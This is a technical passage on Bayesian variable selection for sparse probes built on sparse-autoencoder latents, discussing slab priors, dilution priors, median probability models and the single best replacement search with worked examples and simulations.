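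The calculation assumes that all supports with at least one copy fit equally well. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2021) proves that this holds under the g-prior as near-copies become exact copies. The probability of the labels then depends only on the predictions a support can produce, and a second copy adds no new ones.

With an independent slab, by contrast, the Bayes factor depends on how many copies a support contains. Only the sum of the copies' weights affects the predictions, and with j copies the prior variance of that sum is j times the variance of a single weight. If the slab is wide, this divides the Bayes factor by about √j. The change is negligible when θ = 0.001, because supports with several copies already have very little probability. With θ = ½ and ten copies, it lowers each PIP from 0.5005 to about 0.47, so the same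 threshold excludes all ten.

### The median probability model

The median probability model consists of the predictors with a PIP of at least 0.5. It is a popular summary because even the most probable support often has a tiny probability. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) adds that in many circumstances the median probability model predicts better than the most probable support.

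The argument for keeping latents with a PIP above one half concerns prediction under squared error. The best prediction averages over all supports, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so the best single support is the one whose predictions are closest to that average. When the columns are orthogonal, the squared distance splits into a separate term for each latent. Keeping latent j adds an amount proportional to (1 − PIPⱼ)², and dropping it adds the same multiple of PIPⱼ². Keeping it is therefore better exactly when its PIP exceeds one half.

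Barbieri and Berger proved this in 2004 for g-type priors. They also proved it for correlated predictors that enter in a fixed order, such as successive powers in a polynomial. The 2021 paper extends both results to other slabs. A dictionary of latents has neither orthogonal columns nor a natural order, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Barbieri and colleagues also consider exact copies of one predictor when the other predictors are orthogonal. Under the g-prior, the best single support includes the copied predictor whenever the probability that at least one copy belongs exceeds one half. It can include one or more copies, since the predictions are the same. The median probability model includes either all the copies or none. Including all is optimal, but including none can be a serious mistake. In the example with θ = 0.001 and ten copies, keeping one copy would increase the loss by (1 −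 0.999)², or one millionth, of the squared size of that predictor's contribution, while dropping all ten increases it by 99.8% of that squared size.

They argue that the damage is often small relative to the total error, because uncertainty about many other predictors also contributes to that error. Dropping the copied predictor can even help if it is useless. But they accept that the rule does poorly when one of the copies is crucial for prediction. This case is more worrying for a sparse probe, which may get most of its accuracy from one or two latents.

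A numerical study of less extreme correlation used two predictors, 10 to 100 observations and correlations between −0.9 and 0.9. The median probability model was the best single support in 87% of 6,025 cases, and the most probable support was best in 85%. The median model was best 98% of the time at a correlation of 0.1 in either direction, and 75% of the time at 0.9. When either rule failed, it nearly always selected too few predictors.

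With three predictors whose pairwise correlations were all 0.9 in absolute value, the median model was best in 71% of cases and the most probable support in 63%. However, the median model's error when it missed the optimum averaged 46% above the best achievable, compared with 41% for the most probable support when it missed. The two-predictor study gave all supports equal prior probability (θ = ½), so it offers little reassurance about a probe with θ near 0.0003, where ten copies of a feature would each have a PIP of about 0.1.

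Single-latent PIPs are not enough to find the best support in general. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, show that when all pairs of predictors are equally correlated, the best support also depends on how often predictors appear together. A larger sample doesn't necessarily remove the problem. According to *Bayesian variable selection with shrinking and diffusing priors* (2014), the median model and the most probable support agree with probability approaching one if the posterior probability of the true support also approaches one. That condition fails with ten exact copies of a latent, because the ten equivalent supports still share the probability however many labels are collected.

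### Two correlated latents and the form of the slab

Most correlated latents are not exact copies, so a support might reasonably contain two of them. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner derive the probability of including a second predictor when the first is already in the support. Let r be their correlation and z the test statistic for the second predictor in a regression that includes both. As in the orthogonal case, averaging over the weights divides the odds of inclusion by a factor that depends on the slab:

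g-prior: √(1 + g)

independent slab: √(1 + v(1 − r²) + r²v/(1 + v))

Here v is again the slab's variance divided by the sampling variance of a single latent's weight. With g and v both equal to 1,000, both factors are 31.6 when r = 0. The g-prior's factor stays at 31.6 for any correlation, while the independent slab's factor drops to about 14 at r = 0.9 and 4.7 at r = 0.99. The independent slab penalizes a near-copy of a latent already in the support only a little, because adding it barely widens the range of possible predictions. The independent slab also shrinks the weights more at high correlations, which offsets part of the benefit of the smaller penalty when the evidence for the second latent is strong.

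Correlation also weakens the evidence. For a given estimated weight, z² is proportional to 1 − r². At r = 0.99, z² is 2% of its value for orthogonal columns, so reaching the same z for the second latent requires about 50 times as many texts.

Malsiner-Walli and Wagner also ran their simulations with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring predictors. Each of the 100 datasets had three strong weights of 2, three weak weights of 0.2 and three weights of zero. Averaged over the three predictors of each kind, the PIP exceeded 0.5 in the following shares of datasets:

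| Predictors | Slab | Weak effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 26% | 12% |
| Independent | g-prior | 24% | 9% |
| Correlated | Independent | 54% | 50% |
| Correlated | g-prior | 9% | 4% |

Nearly all the strong effects passed the threshold. When predictors were correlated, the independent slab kept half of the irrelevant ones, and the g-prior missed more than 90% of the weak effects.

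### Priors that allow for redundancy

Another remedy is to change the prior on the supports. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, considers one predictor that is uncorrelated with a group of near-identical ones. The support can include the first predictor, the group, both or neither, and George suggests giving each of these four possibilities a prior probability of ¼, however many members the group has. With ten near-copies and θ = ½, the usual independent prior gives only 1/2,048 to the support that contains the first predictor alone. Each further copy halves this probability, which is a problem if that support is the true one.

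The extra prior probability can cause the model to include a useless predictor. If a latent has exactly zero correlation with 1,000 labels, including it under the g-prior with g = 1,000 makes the labels 31.6 times less probable. But if there are ten copies of this latent, the prior odds of including at least one are 1,023 to 1, by the formula that Barbieri and colleagues derive for θ = ½. The posterior probability of including at least one is therefore 0.97.

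A small θ makes the problem milder. Barbieri and colleagues write that, for every θ, the prior probability of including at least one copy is greater than that of including none, but their formula implies this only when (1 − θ)ᵏ is below ½. With θ = 0.001, that requires at least 693 copies. Smaller groups still gain an advantage roughly in proportion to their size. A single latent with a Bayes factor of 100 has a posterior probability of 0.09, but if there are ten copies of it, the probability that at least one belongs in the model is 0.50.

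A dilution prior removes this advantage by fixing the group's prior probability and dividing it among the members. In a simple version for k exact copies, Barbieri and colleagues give each copy prior probability 1 − (1 − θ)^(1/k). With θ = 0.001 and ten copies, each copy's prior probability is about 0.0001, and the weak group's posterior probability returns to 0.09, the same as for a single latent. In the original example, with a Bayes factor of 100,000, the group's posterior probability is 0.990 and each copy has a PIP of 0.099.

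Dilution therefore corrects the group's probability, but the copies still share it. With θ = ½, dilution lowers the PIP of each of the ten copies from 0.5005 to 0.13, so the median probability model goes from keeping all of them to keeping none. A dilution prior makes sense only if we report results by group.

Whether to dilute depends on what θ describes. If each of ten correlated genes has its own chance of affecting a disease, the undiluted prior is right. The argument for dilution seems stronger for latents, because the number of near-copies depends on the dictionary's width and on the training run. If we retrain the SAE and get three copies instead of one, we have learned nothing new about whether the concept predicts the label.

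Real groups have less obvious boundaries than exact copies, and George outlines three more general constructions:

- One can generate random labels and find the support of a given size that fits them best. A support's prior probability is the share of random labels for which it wins, so similar supports divide their wins. The construction compares every possible support, which is hopeless for a full dictionary.
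- One can multiply the independent prior by the determinant of the correlation matrix of the selected columns. The determinant is 1 for orthogonal columns, 0.02 for two latents with a correlation of 0.99, and zero if the support contains two exact copies.
- One can define a distance between supports and give each a probability proportional to its total distance from the others. If three supports are equally far apart, each gets ⅓. If two of them then become identical, they get ¼ each and the third gets ½.

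The determinant is easy to compute, but it penalises only redundancy within a support. Ten supports that each contain a different single copy all have a determinant of 1. With θ = 0.001, such supports hold nearly all of the group's probability, so the adjustment has almost no effect on a sparse probe. George recognises this limitation and also warns against using dilution to compare two particular supports, since their relative merit shouldn't depend on whether a third is available.

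The beta-binomial prior, which treats θ as unknown, only partly corrects for redundancy. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that it handles redundancy far better than a fixed θ, but their main comparison is with θ = ½. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with ten copies of one latent and four other latents already in the support, a uniform prior on θ gives odds of about 0.0031 to 1 that at least one copy belongs, roughly ten times the odds for a single latent. A fixed θ of 5/16,384 gives nearly the same result. The beta-binomial prior prevents the odds from doubling with every copy, as they do when θ = ½, but they still grow in proportion to the number of copies. George also notes that putting a prior on θ doesn't produce dilution.

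Applied researchers sometimes use a blunter rule. *Modelling the geographical distribution of soil-transmitted helminth infections in Bolivia* sorts 40 candidate predictors into 19 groups and allows at most one predictor from any set with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. This rules out redundant supports, but it also prevents the model from including two highly correlated predictors when both matter. The choice within a group can still be arbitrary.

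All these methods make correlated predictors less likely to enter together, which can be a mistake. *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional linear models using an empirical correlation-adaptive prior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses the data to determine whether to favour or penalise correlated sets. The prior covariance of the weights in S is proportional to a power of X_SᵀX_S. A power of −1 gives the covariance structure of the g-prior, a power of zero makes the weights independent, and a positive power pulls the weights of correlated predictors towards each other. The power also enters the prior on supports, where positive values favour correlated sets and negative values favour sets with little correlation.

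In their illustration with five predictors, only the first two have nonzero weights. When neighbouring predictors have a correlation of 0.8, a power of −1 favours the support with only the first predictor, while a sufficiently large positive power favours the correct pair. At a low correlation, large positive powers favour a support that wrongly adds the third predictor. Liu and colleagues prove that their method finds the true support as the data grow, but they assume that small sets of columns are far from linearly dependent, which is false when one column is an exact copy of another.

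### Should a prior depend on the activations?

The g-prior, dilution priors and the correlation-adaptive prior all use X. One objection is that a prior should express what someone believes about the weights before seeing the data. If adding unlabelled texts to X changes the prior, it is unclear whose belief it represents. The g-prior can also look implausible as a belief, because few people would expect two near-copies to have large weights of opposite sign. For two standardised latents with a correlation of 0.99, the g-prior makes the standard deviation of the difference between their weights 14 times that of the sum.

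The usual reply is that a prior can use the activations X without using the labels y twice, because regression models y given X, and X alone contains no evidence about the weights. George similarly notes, in discussing dilution, that one can establish that two predictors are proxies for each other without looking at y.

The g-prior also looks more reasonable as a belief about predictions. The large difference in weights multiplies a small difference in activations, and the resulting predictions are equally uncertain in every direction that the selected columns span. Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Perrakis (2016), in *Variations of Power-Expected-Posterior Priors in Normal Regression Models*, build related priors from imaginary labels. They give each of the n rows of X an imaginary label, then downweight these labels until together they count as about one observation. The prior then represents what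 someone would believe after very little evidence from the same design.

This reply is convincing for priors that use only X. It doesn't cover Liu and colleagues' prior, which also uses the labels because it is centred near the least-squares estimates. They defend that choice as computationally convenient and support it with proofs about the posterior's behaviour in large samples. Even for the g-prior and dilution priors, anyone reporting a PIP should state which texts determined the prior, because the same labels can give a different PIP when the correlations come from another collection of texts.

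### Copies that no data can separate

If an encoder treats each latent separately, two latents with the same encoder weights and bias always have the same activations. No labelled dataset can then be used to tell which of them belongs to the support, and a prior that favours one only adds an assumption. If two latents have the same activations only on the available texts, other texts may separate them.

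Suppose latents A and B have a correlation of 0.99, only A has a nonzero weight, and there are enough texts to give A an expected z of 5 on its own. With normal noise, B fits the labels better than A in about 36% of samples, so any method that keeps just the better-fitting latent would choose the wrong one that often. Using 12 times as many texts lowers this error rate to 11%. Keeping the original number of texts but choosing them so that the correlation is 0.9 lowers it to 13%.

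In *Bayesian Variable Selection in Multivariate Regression Under Collinearity in the Design Matrix*, Ghosh and Li (2025) give an example in which more data resolves the uncertainty. They simulated four related responses and ten predictors, with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring predictors. Only two predictors mattered, with weights of 1.25 and −1. In one dataset of 40 observations, a spike-and-slab model of all four responses estimated both weights as nearly zero. With 200 observations, its estimates were close to the true values. Correlation between the predictors was only part of the difficulty, since 40 observations were enough to detect both predictors when each response was fitted separately. The joint model failed because it also had to estimate the correlations between the errors, which a probe with a single label doesn't need to do.

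For a probe, choosing texts on which the candidate latents activate differently may take less effort than collecting many more like those already in the dataset. French passages typed without accents, or Portuguese passages with them, would help separate a latent for French function words from one for accented letters. But the resulting PIPs apply to the enlarged collection, where unaccented French may be much more common than in the texts the probe will classify.

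## How single best replacement searches, and where it gets stuck

Once the prior has fixed λ, single best replacement (SBR) searches for the support with the lowest penalised error by adding or removing one latent at a time. It is fast enough for a full SAE dictionary, but it can stop at a support that is not the best.

### The algorithm

Charles Soussen, Jérôme Idier, David Brie and Junbo Duan introduced SBR in 2011, in *From Bernoulli-Gaussian deconvolution to sparse signal restoration*. Let E(S) be half the squared error of the least-squares fit that uses only the latents in S. The cost of a support is then E(S) + λ|S|, and the search runs as follows:

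```
S ← empty set
repeat:
    for each latent j from 1 to p:
        T_j ← S with j added if it is absent, or removed if it is present
        cost_j ← E(T_j) + λ|T_j|
    b ← the latent with the lowest cost_j
    if cost_b ≥ E(S) + λ|S|: stop and return S
    S ← T_b
```

Removing a latent lowers the objective if E rises by less than λ, so SBR can drop a latent that looked useful at first but became redundant after SBR added others.

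Single best replacement (SBR) adapts an older algorithm, single most likely replacement, which Soussen traces in lecture slides to a 1982 paper by Kormylo and Mendel. Both change one entry of the support at a time, but the older algorithm's objective includes a ridge term that SBR drops.

Statisticians have long used similar searches, called stepwise regression. The earliest one known to Herzet and Drémeau (2014, *Bayesian Pursuit Algorithms*) is Efroymson's from 1960, which adds or removes a predictor when the error passes a threshold taken from a hypothesis test. They note that most such procedures are not derived from an optimisation problem. SBR, by contrast, lowers a single objective at every step, and proofs about it rely on this.

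With λ = 0, no removal can lower the cost, so SBR only adds latents. Soussen, Idier and colleagues point out in *Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ0-regularized least-squares* (2014) that SBR is then the same as orthogonal least squares, which statisticians call forward selection. The opposite strategy starts with every latent and only removes them. This doesn't work when there are more latents than texts, because the full set fits the labels exactly and usually still does after any single removal, so there is no way to tell a good removal from a bad one. The backward algorithms in *On the Optimality of Backward Regression* (2021) therefore require linearly independent columns.

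### The cost of a step

Each step compares p supports, but SBR doesn't have to fit p regressions. Let r be the residual, meaning the labels minus the current predictions, and let x̃ⱼ be the part of column xⱼ that the latents in S cannot reproduce. Adding latent j lowers E by

(xⱼᵀr)² / (2‖x̃ⱼ‖²)

Removing latent j from S raises E by β̂ⱼ²/(2cⱼ), where β̂ⱼ is its fitted weight and cⱼ is its diagonal entry in (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹. There are only |S| removals to check, so checking them takes little compute.

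For the additions, the search needs two numbers per latent, xⱼᵀr and ‖x̃ⱼ‖², and it can keep both up to date. Suppose latent a enters the support. Let q be x̃ₐ rescaled to length 1, and let tⱼ = xⱼᵀq. The two numbers become

xⱼᵀr − tⱼ(qᵀy) and ‖x̃ⱼ‖² − tⱼ²

Multiplying Xᵀ by q gives every tⱼ at once. When the search removes a latent, the same formulas apply with plus signs, and q is computed from the part of its column that the remaining latents cannot reproduce.

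*Efficient Least Residual Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Recovery* (2020) uses a scheme like this to run orthogonal least squares with one multiplication by the dictionary per step. The original SBR implementation instead updates a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix whose product with its transpose is X_SᵀX_S, and solves a small triangular system for each candidate. *Fast QR methods for statistical applications* (Bernardi, Cattelan and Busatto, 2024) describes similar updates for the QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as the product of an orthogonal matrix and a triangular one.

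Refitting every candidate would take on the order of np|S|² multiplications per step. With the running updates, a step takes about np + n|S|, and the Cholesky version adds roughly p|S|²/2. For n = 1,000 texts, p = 65,536 latents and |S| = 10 latents in the support, refitting takes 6.6 billion multiplications per step and the running updates take about 66 million. Polson and Sun's measured times fit this scaling reasonably well. Their SBR runs averaged 0.011 seconds with 120 observations and 100 predictors, and 0.046 seconds with 300 observations and 200 predictors, so the time rose about fourfold while np rose fivefold.

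### What the stopping rule guarantees

Every change lowers the objective, so SBR never returns to a support it has left. Because there are finitely many supports, the search must eventually stop, at a point where no single addition or removal would lower the objective. Soussen and colleagues express this condition as bounds on λ, which is at least the largest reduction in E from any addition and at most the smallest increase in E from any removal.

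The proof alone allows as many steps as there are possible supports, but the supports stay small. The objective starts at ½‖y‖² and only decreases, so |S| can't exceed ‖y‖²/2λ. With 1,000 balanced labels, five expected latents among 65,536 and a noise variance of 0.25, the support never holds more than 52 latents.

SBR is not guaranteed to find the support with the lowest objective value, or even one close to it. Its stopping condition is still stronger than the usual definition of a local minimum, which considers only tiny changes to the weights. *Relax and Follow* (Essafri, Calatroni and Soubies, 2026) explains that a weight vector is a local minimum of the l0 objective whenever it is the best fit on its own support. Switching on another weight adds λ to the objective, however small the weight is. Every support therefore produces a local minimum, but SBR stops only at those that no single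 change to the support would improve.

Once one of several exact copies of a feature is in the support, x̃ⱼ is zero for the others and the formula for their gain becomes 0/0, so the code has to skip them. The code's tie-breaking rule, such as column order, alone determines which copy gets in. SBR is deterministic, so getting the same copy after rerunning it on the same data is not evidence that the choice was right.

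### A broad latent and two specific ones

Three latents are enough to show how the search can fail. Let x₁ and x₂ be orthogonal columns of length 1, and let the labels be y = x₁ + x₂. Let x₃ = 0.671(x₁ + x₂) + 0.316u, where u has length 1 and is orthogonal to x₁ and x₂. Then x₃ also has length 1, is equally correlated with x₁ and x₂, and has a squared correlation of 0.9 with y. For example, y might mark texts in French or Spanish, with x₁ a latent for French, x₂ a latent for Spanish and x₃ a broad latent for Romance languages that is also active on Italian.

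| Support | E | Cost at λ = 0.02 | Cost at λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.505 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.101 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

At λ = 0.02, SBR first adds x₃, by far the best single latent. The residual's inner product with x₁ is then 1 − 0.671 × 1.342 = 0.1, and the part of x₁ orthogonal to x₃ has squared length 0.55. Adding x₁ would therefore lower E by 0.1²/(2 × 0.55) = 0.0091, which is less than λ. By symmetry, adding x₂ would lower E by the same amount. SBR therefore stops with an objective of 0.12, although the support {x₁, x₂} has an objective of 0.04. To reach that support, SBR would have to add both x₁ and x₂ before removing x₃, and the first addition would raise the objective.

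At λ = 0.005, the gain of 0.0091 exceeds the penalty for adding a latent. SBR adds x₃, then the two specific latents, x₁ and x₂, in either order because they are tied. The three together fit y exactly with a weight of zero on x₃, so removing x₃ lowers the penalty by 0.005 without increasing the error. The search ends at {x₁, x₂}, which is optimal. Forward selection with the same penalty would have kept all three latents.

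SBR returns the wrong support for every λ between 0.0091 and 0.1. Above 0.1, x₃ alone does minimize the objective. To convert this range into numbers of texts, we assume that the same correlations hold in the sample, that the prior expects five latents among 65,536, and that the noise variance equals the variance of the labels. The two specific latents are then the better support once there are about 190 texts, but SBR doesn't find them until there are about 2,100.

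Updating the noise variance at each iteration, as Herzet and Drémeau's algorithms can, would narrow this gap. The broad latent leaves only a tenth of the variance unexplained, so λ would fall tenfold and the search would escape once it had about 210 texts.

The mistake hurts prediction only slightly, because x₃ explains 90% of the variance, but the selected support contains neither of the latents that determine the label.

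### Two latents that are useful only together

SBR can also stop before selecting any latents. Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts are French, and 5 of the French texts are parliamentary debates. One latent is active on all French text, and another is active on all French text except debates. If the label marks French debates, the difference between the two latents predicts it perfectly, but each latent alone explains only 0.5% of the label's variance.

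Each latent has a |z| of about 2.2, below the threshold of about 4.4 for five expected latents among 65,536. Unless some other latent passes the threshold, SBR returns the empty support. Lowering λ would not reliably fix this, because about 1,600 irrelevant latents would have a |z| above 2.2 by chance if their test statistics were normally distributed. The dictionary may also contain a latent for parliamentary debates, and SBR would then find it immediately.

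### Following the penalty

In the example with the broad latent, SBR finds the best support at λ = 0.005 but not at λ = 0.02, even though the same support is optimal at both. This suggests searching at many values of λ and pooling the supports found. For a fixed support S, the objective E(S) + λ|S| is a straight line in λ with intercept E(S) and slope |S|, so a support found at one λ can be evaluated at any other without a new fit. Taking the lowest line over all supports at each λ gives a curve with finitely many straight segments. The supports whose lines form these segments make up the l0 path.

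Soussen and colleagues propose two ways to approximate the path. Continuation single best replacement (CSBR) starts by running SBR at a high λ. It then lowers λ to the exact value at which adding some feature would leave the objective unchanged, adds that feature and runs SBR again. In the example, CSBR selects x₃ at λ = 0.9 and next stops at λ = 0.0091, where it moves to {x₁, x₂}. It keeps x₃ for every λ in between because it never goes back to a higher penalty.

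The second method, l0 regularisation path descent, keeps a list of supports that together form the lowest curve found so far. It repeatedly takes the smallest support whose neighbours it hasn't yet examined and finds the best latent to add and the best to remove. A new support joins the list if its line passes below the curve at any λ, and supports that no longer touch the curve drop out. On the three latents, the list grows to include {x₁, x₃} and then all three latents together. Removing x₃ from the full set gives {x₁, x₂}, whose line is the lowest for every λ below 0.1, so the method recovers the true path, including the correct answer at λ = 0.02.

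This success depends on when the search stops. To save time, path descent can be set to ignore penalties below some value. If that value were 0.02, the search would end before it examined {x₁, x₃} and would never find {x₁, x₂}. Someone interested in one particular λ should therefore let the search continue well below it. In their tests, Soussen and colleagues set this limit at half the smallest penalty of interest, or 0.8 times that penalty for large problems.

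They compared the methods on deconvolution, where each column is a shifted copy of the same smooth bump and neighbouring columns are nearly interchangeable. Some tests had no noise, so the true support fitted the data perfectly and failures came mostly from the search. One of these had 75 observations and 252 columns, ten of them in the true support. In each method's best result over 11 penalties, the average number of columns missed or wrongly included was 5.3 for SBR, 3.5 for CSBR and 0.3 for path descent. In a larger problem with 450 observations and 756 columns, path descent averaged 2.5 errors. A method that solves a series of reweighted l1 problems, which penalise the size of the weights instead of their number, averaged 0.8.

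In tests on noisy problems with more columns than observations, every method recovered few of the true columns, and most reached similar objective values. A better search could hardly have helped, because the data did not identify the true columns. Noisy labels and near-duplicate latents could cause the same problem for a sparse probe.

### Why some sizes never appear

The earlier example with half squared errors of 60, 55 and 40 showed that the l0 path can skip a support size. For the general condition, let fₖ be the lowest value of E that any support of size k achieves. Size k is optimal at λ only if no smaller or larger support is cheaper, which requires

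(fₖ − fᵢ)/(i − k) ≤ λ ≤ (fⱼ − fₖ)/(k − j)

for every larger size i and every smaller size j. Polson and Sun print this condition without the two divisions, which makes it wrong when the sizes differ by more than one. In a plot of fₖ against k, the sizes that satisfy it lie on the lower edge of the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would take if stretched around the points from below. A size whose point lies above that edge is never optimal, whatever the penalty.

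The debate latents leave such a gap at size one because the first latent lowers E by only 0.5% of its starting value and the second removes the remaining 99.5%.

Soussen and colleagues prove that every support on the penalised path is still the best of its size. The gaps matter mainly to someone who wants a probe with exactly five latents, for example to compare several dictionaries at the same k. That person needs a search that holds the size fixed.

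### Swaps and relaxations

When the number of latents is fixed, the natural move is a swap, which removes one latent and adds another. *Efficient Least Residual Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Recovery* proposes a method that starts with k + 1 latents from forward selection, then repeatedly replaces the selected latent that contributes least with the unselected latent that contributes most. *On the Optimality of Backward Regression* describes a related family of searches that can swap several latents at a time.

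For k = 2, forward selection on the three-latent example returns x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, with an error of 0.091. Swapping x₃ for whichever of x₁ and x₂ is missing reduces the error to zero. But swaps do not help the penalised search at λ = 0.02, which stops at x₃ alone, because swapping x₃ for x₁ would raise the objective from 0.12 to 0.52. Replacing x₃ with both x₁ and x₂ in a single move would lower it.

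The software package L0Learn combines a local search of this kind with coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time with the others fixed. For columns of length 1, coordinate descent keeps a weight only if its square exceeds 2λ. When the support is {x₃}, the best weight for x₁ with x₃'s weight fixed is 0.1, so x₁ enters only when λ is below 0.005. SBR refits all the weights when it evaluates an addition, so it already accepts x₁ at λ = 0.0091.

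Like CSBR, L0Learn lowers the penalty step by step. According to Essafri and colleagues, it calculates a penalty at which the current solution stops being stable, moves slightly below it and restarts from the current weights. In the example, when the penalty falls just below 0.005, coordinate descent adds both specific latents. The weight on x₃ then shrinks by a tenth in each round and drops to zero after about 25 rounds.

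Essafri and colleagues' own method, L0PathBrex, replaces the l0 penalty with a continuous one. The penalty on a weight rises from zero to λ as the weight grows to size α, and stays at λ beyond that. They choose its shape so that the objective curves downwards along each weight between zero and α, which means no local minimum can have a weight in that range. The new objective has the same global minima as the original, and its local minima are a subset of the original ones.

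Some bad local minima remain. For example, the support {x₃} is still a local minimum for every λ between about 0.005 and 0.9 under the least restrictive choice of α for squared error, which is about √(2λ) for columns of length 1. L0PathBrex addresses this by restarting from each solution at values of λ just above and just below the range where that solution is stable. After several passes, it assembles the path from all the solutions it has found. If the solver reaches {x₁, x₂} at a low λ, this last step assigns that support to every λ below 0.1, as path descent does.

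Essafri and colleagues report that L0PathBrex beat L0Learn in all their experiments with squared error and logistic loss, on both simulated and real data. It also beat path descent, which they included in some of these experiments.

### Exact solvers

Mixed-integer solvers can prove that a support is optimal, which none of these searches can do. They give each latent a 0-or-1 variable for whether its weight may be nonzero. Allowing fractions between 0 and 1 makes the problem easy to solve, and the solution gives a lower bound on the objective. The solver then picks a latent, splits the supports into those that contain it and those that don't, and calculates a bound for each group. It discards any group whose bound exceeds the objective of a support it has already found, so a good starting support lets it discard more groups early. Polson and Sun describe how *Best Subset Selection via a Modern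 Optimization Lens* finds a starting support by taking gradient steps and keeping only the k largest weights after each step.

Cutting-plane methods build the bound differently, using a ridge term ‖β‖²/2γ. Let C(S) be the lowest value of half the squared error plus the ridge term on support S, and let r be the residual of that fit. Every other support T then satisfies

C(T) ≥ C(S) − (γ/2)[Σ(xⱼᵀr)² over latents only in T − Σ(xⱼᵀr)² over latents only in S]

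One fit gives a lower bound on the objective value for every support. The solver chooses the support of size k with the lowest bound, fits it, and adds the new inequality to its collection. It stops when the lowest bound equals the objective value of the best support it has found.

How well this works depends on the ridge term, and therefore on the width of the slab, since γ is the slab's variance divided by the noise variance. In the three-latent example with γ = 1, fitting x₃ gives a lower bound of 0.47 on the value of {x₁, x₂}, close to the true value of 0.50. With γ = 10, the true value is 0.09 and the bound is −0.07, which is useless because the value can't be negative. So the wide slabs that justify the plain l0 penalty also make its solution harder to certify this way.

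Near-duplicates cause a second difficulty. If five selected latents each have three near-copies, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 supports with almost the same objective value, and the solver has to rule out all but one. Proving which support is best may also be of little value. Under the g-prior, a difference of 0.1 noise variances in the objective makes the better support only about 1.1 times as probable. Someone who wants to identify the right latents would learn more from a list of the near-ties. Evaluating every one-for-one swap for a ten-latent support takes about ten times the work of one SBR step.

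### A dictionary of 65,000 latents

For 1,000 texts and 65,536 latents, the matrix X takes 262 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. The matrix of all pairwise correlations would take 17 gigabytes, but SBR doesn't need it. Storing only the nonzero entries of X takes much less memory, because SAE activations are mostly zero. If 100 latents are active at the last token of each text, X has 100,000 nonzero entries, which fit in about a megabyte. Centring the columns would fill in the zeros, but the running updates can avoid this because the entries of q sum to zero, which makes xⱼᵀq the same whether or not xⱼ is centred. The reduction is smaller if one averages activations over whole passages, since many more latents are then active at least once.

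SBR can therefore search the whole dictionary directly. Exact solvers and most posterior samplers don't scale well to this size, so people usually screen the latents first, for example by keeping the 1,000 with the strongest individual correlations with the label. Such a screen could lose either of the two kinds of latent that caused problems above. The two debate latents have a |z| of 2.2, but chance alone would put the cut-off for the top 1,000 at about 2.4. The specific latents x₁ and x₂ each have a squared correlation of 0.5 with the label, which would normally be enough to make the list. But if the dictionary contains hundreds of broad latents similar to x₃, these could fill the list and exclude both specific ones. Even an exact solver could not then recover the best support of the full dictionary.

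Re-ranking the latents by their correlation with the residual after each selection reduces the crowding, because near-copies of a selected latent drop down the list. The solver could also start from all the latents in the supports that SBR or path descent visits at many penalties, plus the latents that could replace each of them in a swap.

When latents are screened by the label, the prior should keep its original θ, because the screened latents were chosen from the whole dictionary. If 1,000 of 65,536 latents are kept and θ is raised from 5/65,536 to 5/1,000, the threshold for |z| falls from about 4.4 to 3.3. About 75 irrelevant latents from the original dictionary would exceed the lower threshold by chance, compared with about one at the original threshold. For the same reason, a test of the probe's accuracy on held-out texts is fair only if those texts were not used in the screening.

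A screen that ignores the labels avoids this problem. Latents that are never active on the sample can be removed without any loss. With balanced labels and 1,000 texts, a latent active on m of them has a z² of at most 1,000m/(1,000 − m), so one active on fewer than 19 texts can't be the first to enter the support. It might still enter later to correct a few texts that the probe gets wrong, so removing all such latents in advance is an approximation.

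Logistic loss makes the search slower. The formula for the gain from an addition is exact only for squared error, so under logistic loss each candidate needs its own iterative fit. As a compromise, the search can rank the additions by the score test and refit only the best few dozen. The test weights each text by its predicted probability times one minus that probability. These weights change after every refit, so the search must recompute the length of x̃ⱼ for every latent, which takes about np|S| multiplications. With ten latents in the support, a step takes roughly ten times as much computation as under squared error.

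L0Learn and L0PathBrex handle logistic loss directly. Essafri and colleagues' objective allows a ridge term alongside the l0 penalty, and the ridge term guarantees that a solution exists even when a latent separates the classes perfectly. With that term, SBR's stopping argument still holds under logistic loss if the search accepts a change only after a full refit confirms that it lowers the objective. But if the search refits only a shortlist of candidates, a single change might still improve its final support, because a useful latent may have ranked too low to be tested.

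## Simulations in which the true subset is known

When researchers generate the labels themselves, they know which predictors produced them, so they can check whether a method finds those predictors and whether its posterior inclusion probabilities are calibrated. Results for single best replacement range from near-perfect recovery to worse than selecting nothing, depending mainly on how strong the signal is and how similar the predictors are to each other.

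### Strong signals and distinct columns

Polson and Sun compared SBR with five other methods on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 120 observations of 100 predictors. They built the predictors from five shared random factors plus independent noise. This gives a typical pair a correlation of about 0.35 in absolute value, and even the most correlated pair rarely reaches 0.9. Ten predictors had nonzero weights, which were the integers from −5 to 5 excluding zero. The signal-to-noise ratio was 20 decibels, so the signal's variance was 100 times that of the noise.

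Polson and Sun compared SBR with the lasso, which penalises the total size of the weights instead of their number, and the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso. They also compared it with ordinary least squares, a spike-and-slab sampler, and the Bayesian bridge, which shrinks weights without a spike at zero. They chose the penalties for SBR, the lasso and the elastic net by cross-validation, which compares penalties by their error on held-out data.

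SBR and the spike-and-slab posterior mean estimated the weights about equally well, and better than the other four methods. SBR, the lasso, the elastic net and the sampler (with a PIP threshold of 0.5) selected the ten true predictors in almost every dataset. The lasso and the elastic net also selected many irrelevant predictors, far more than SBR and the sampler did.

SBR was much faster than the sampler. With 120 observations and 100 predictors, the sampler took about 10 seconds on average. With 300 observations and 200 predictors, SBR took 0.046 seconds, while the sampler took more than 170 seconds and could take 40 minutes on a single run.

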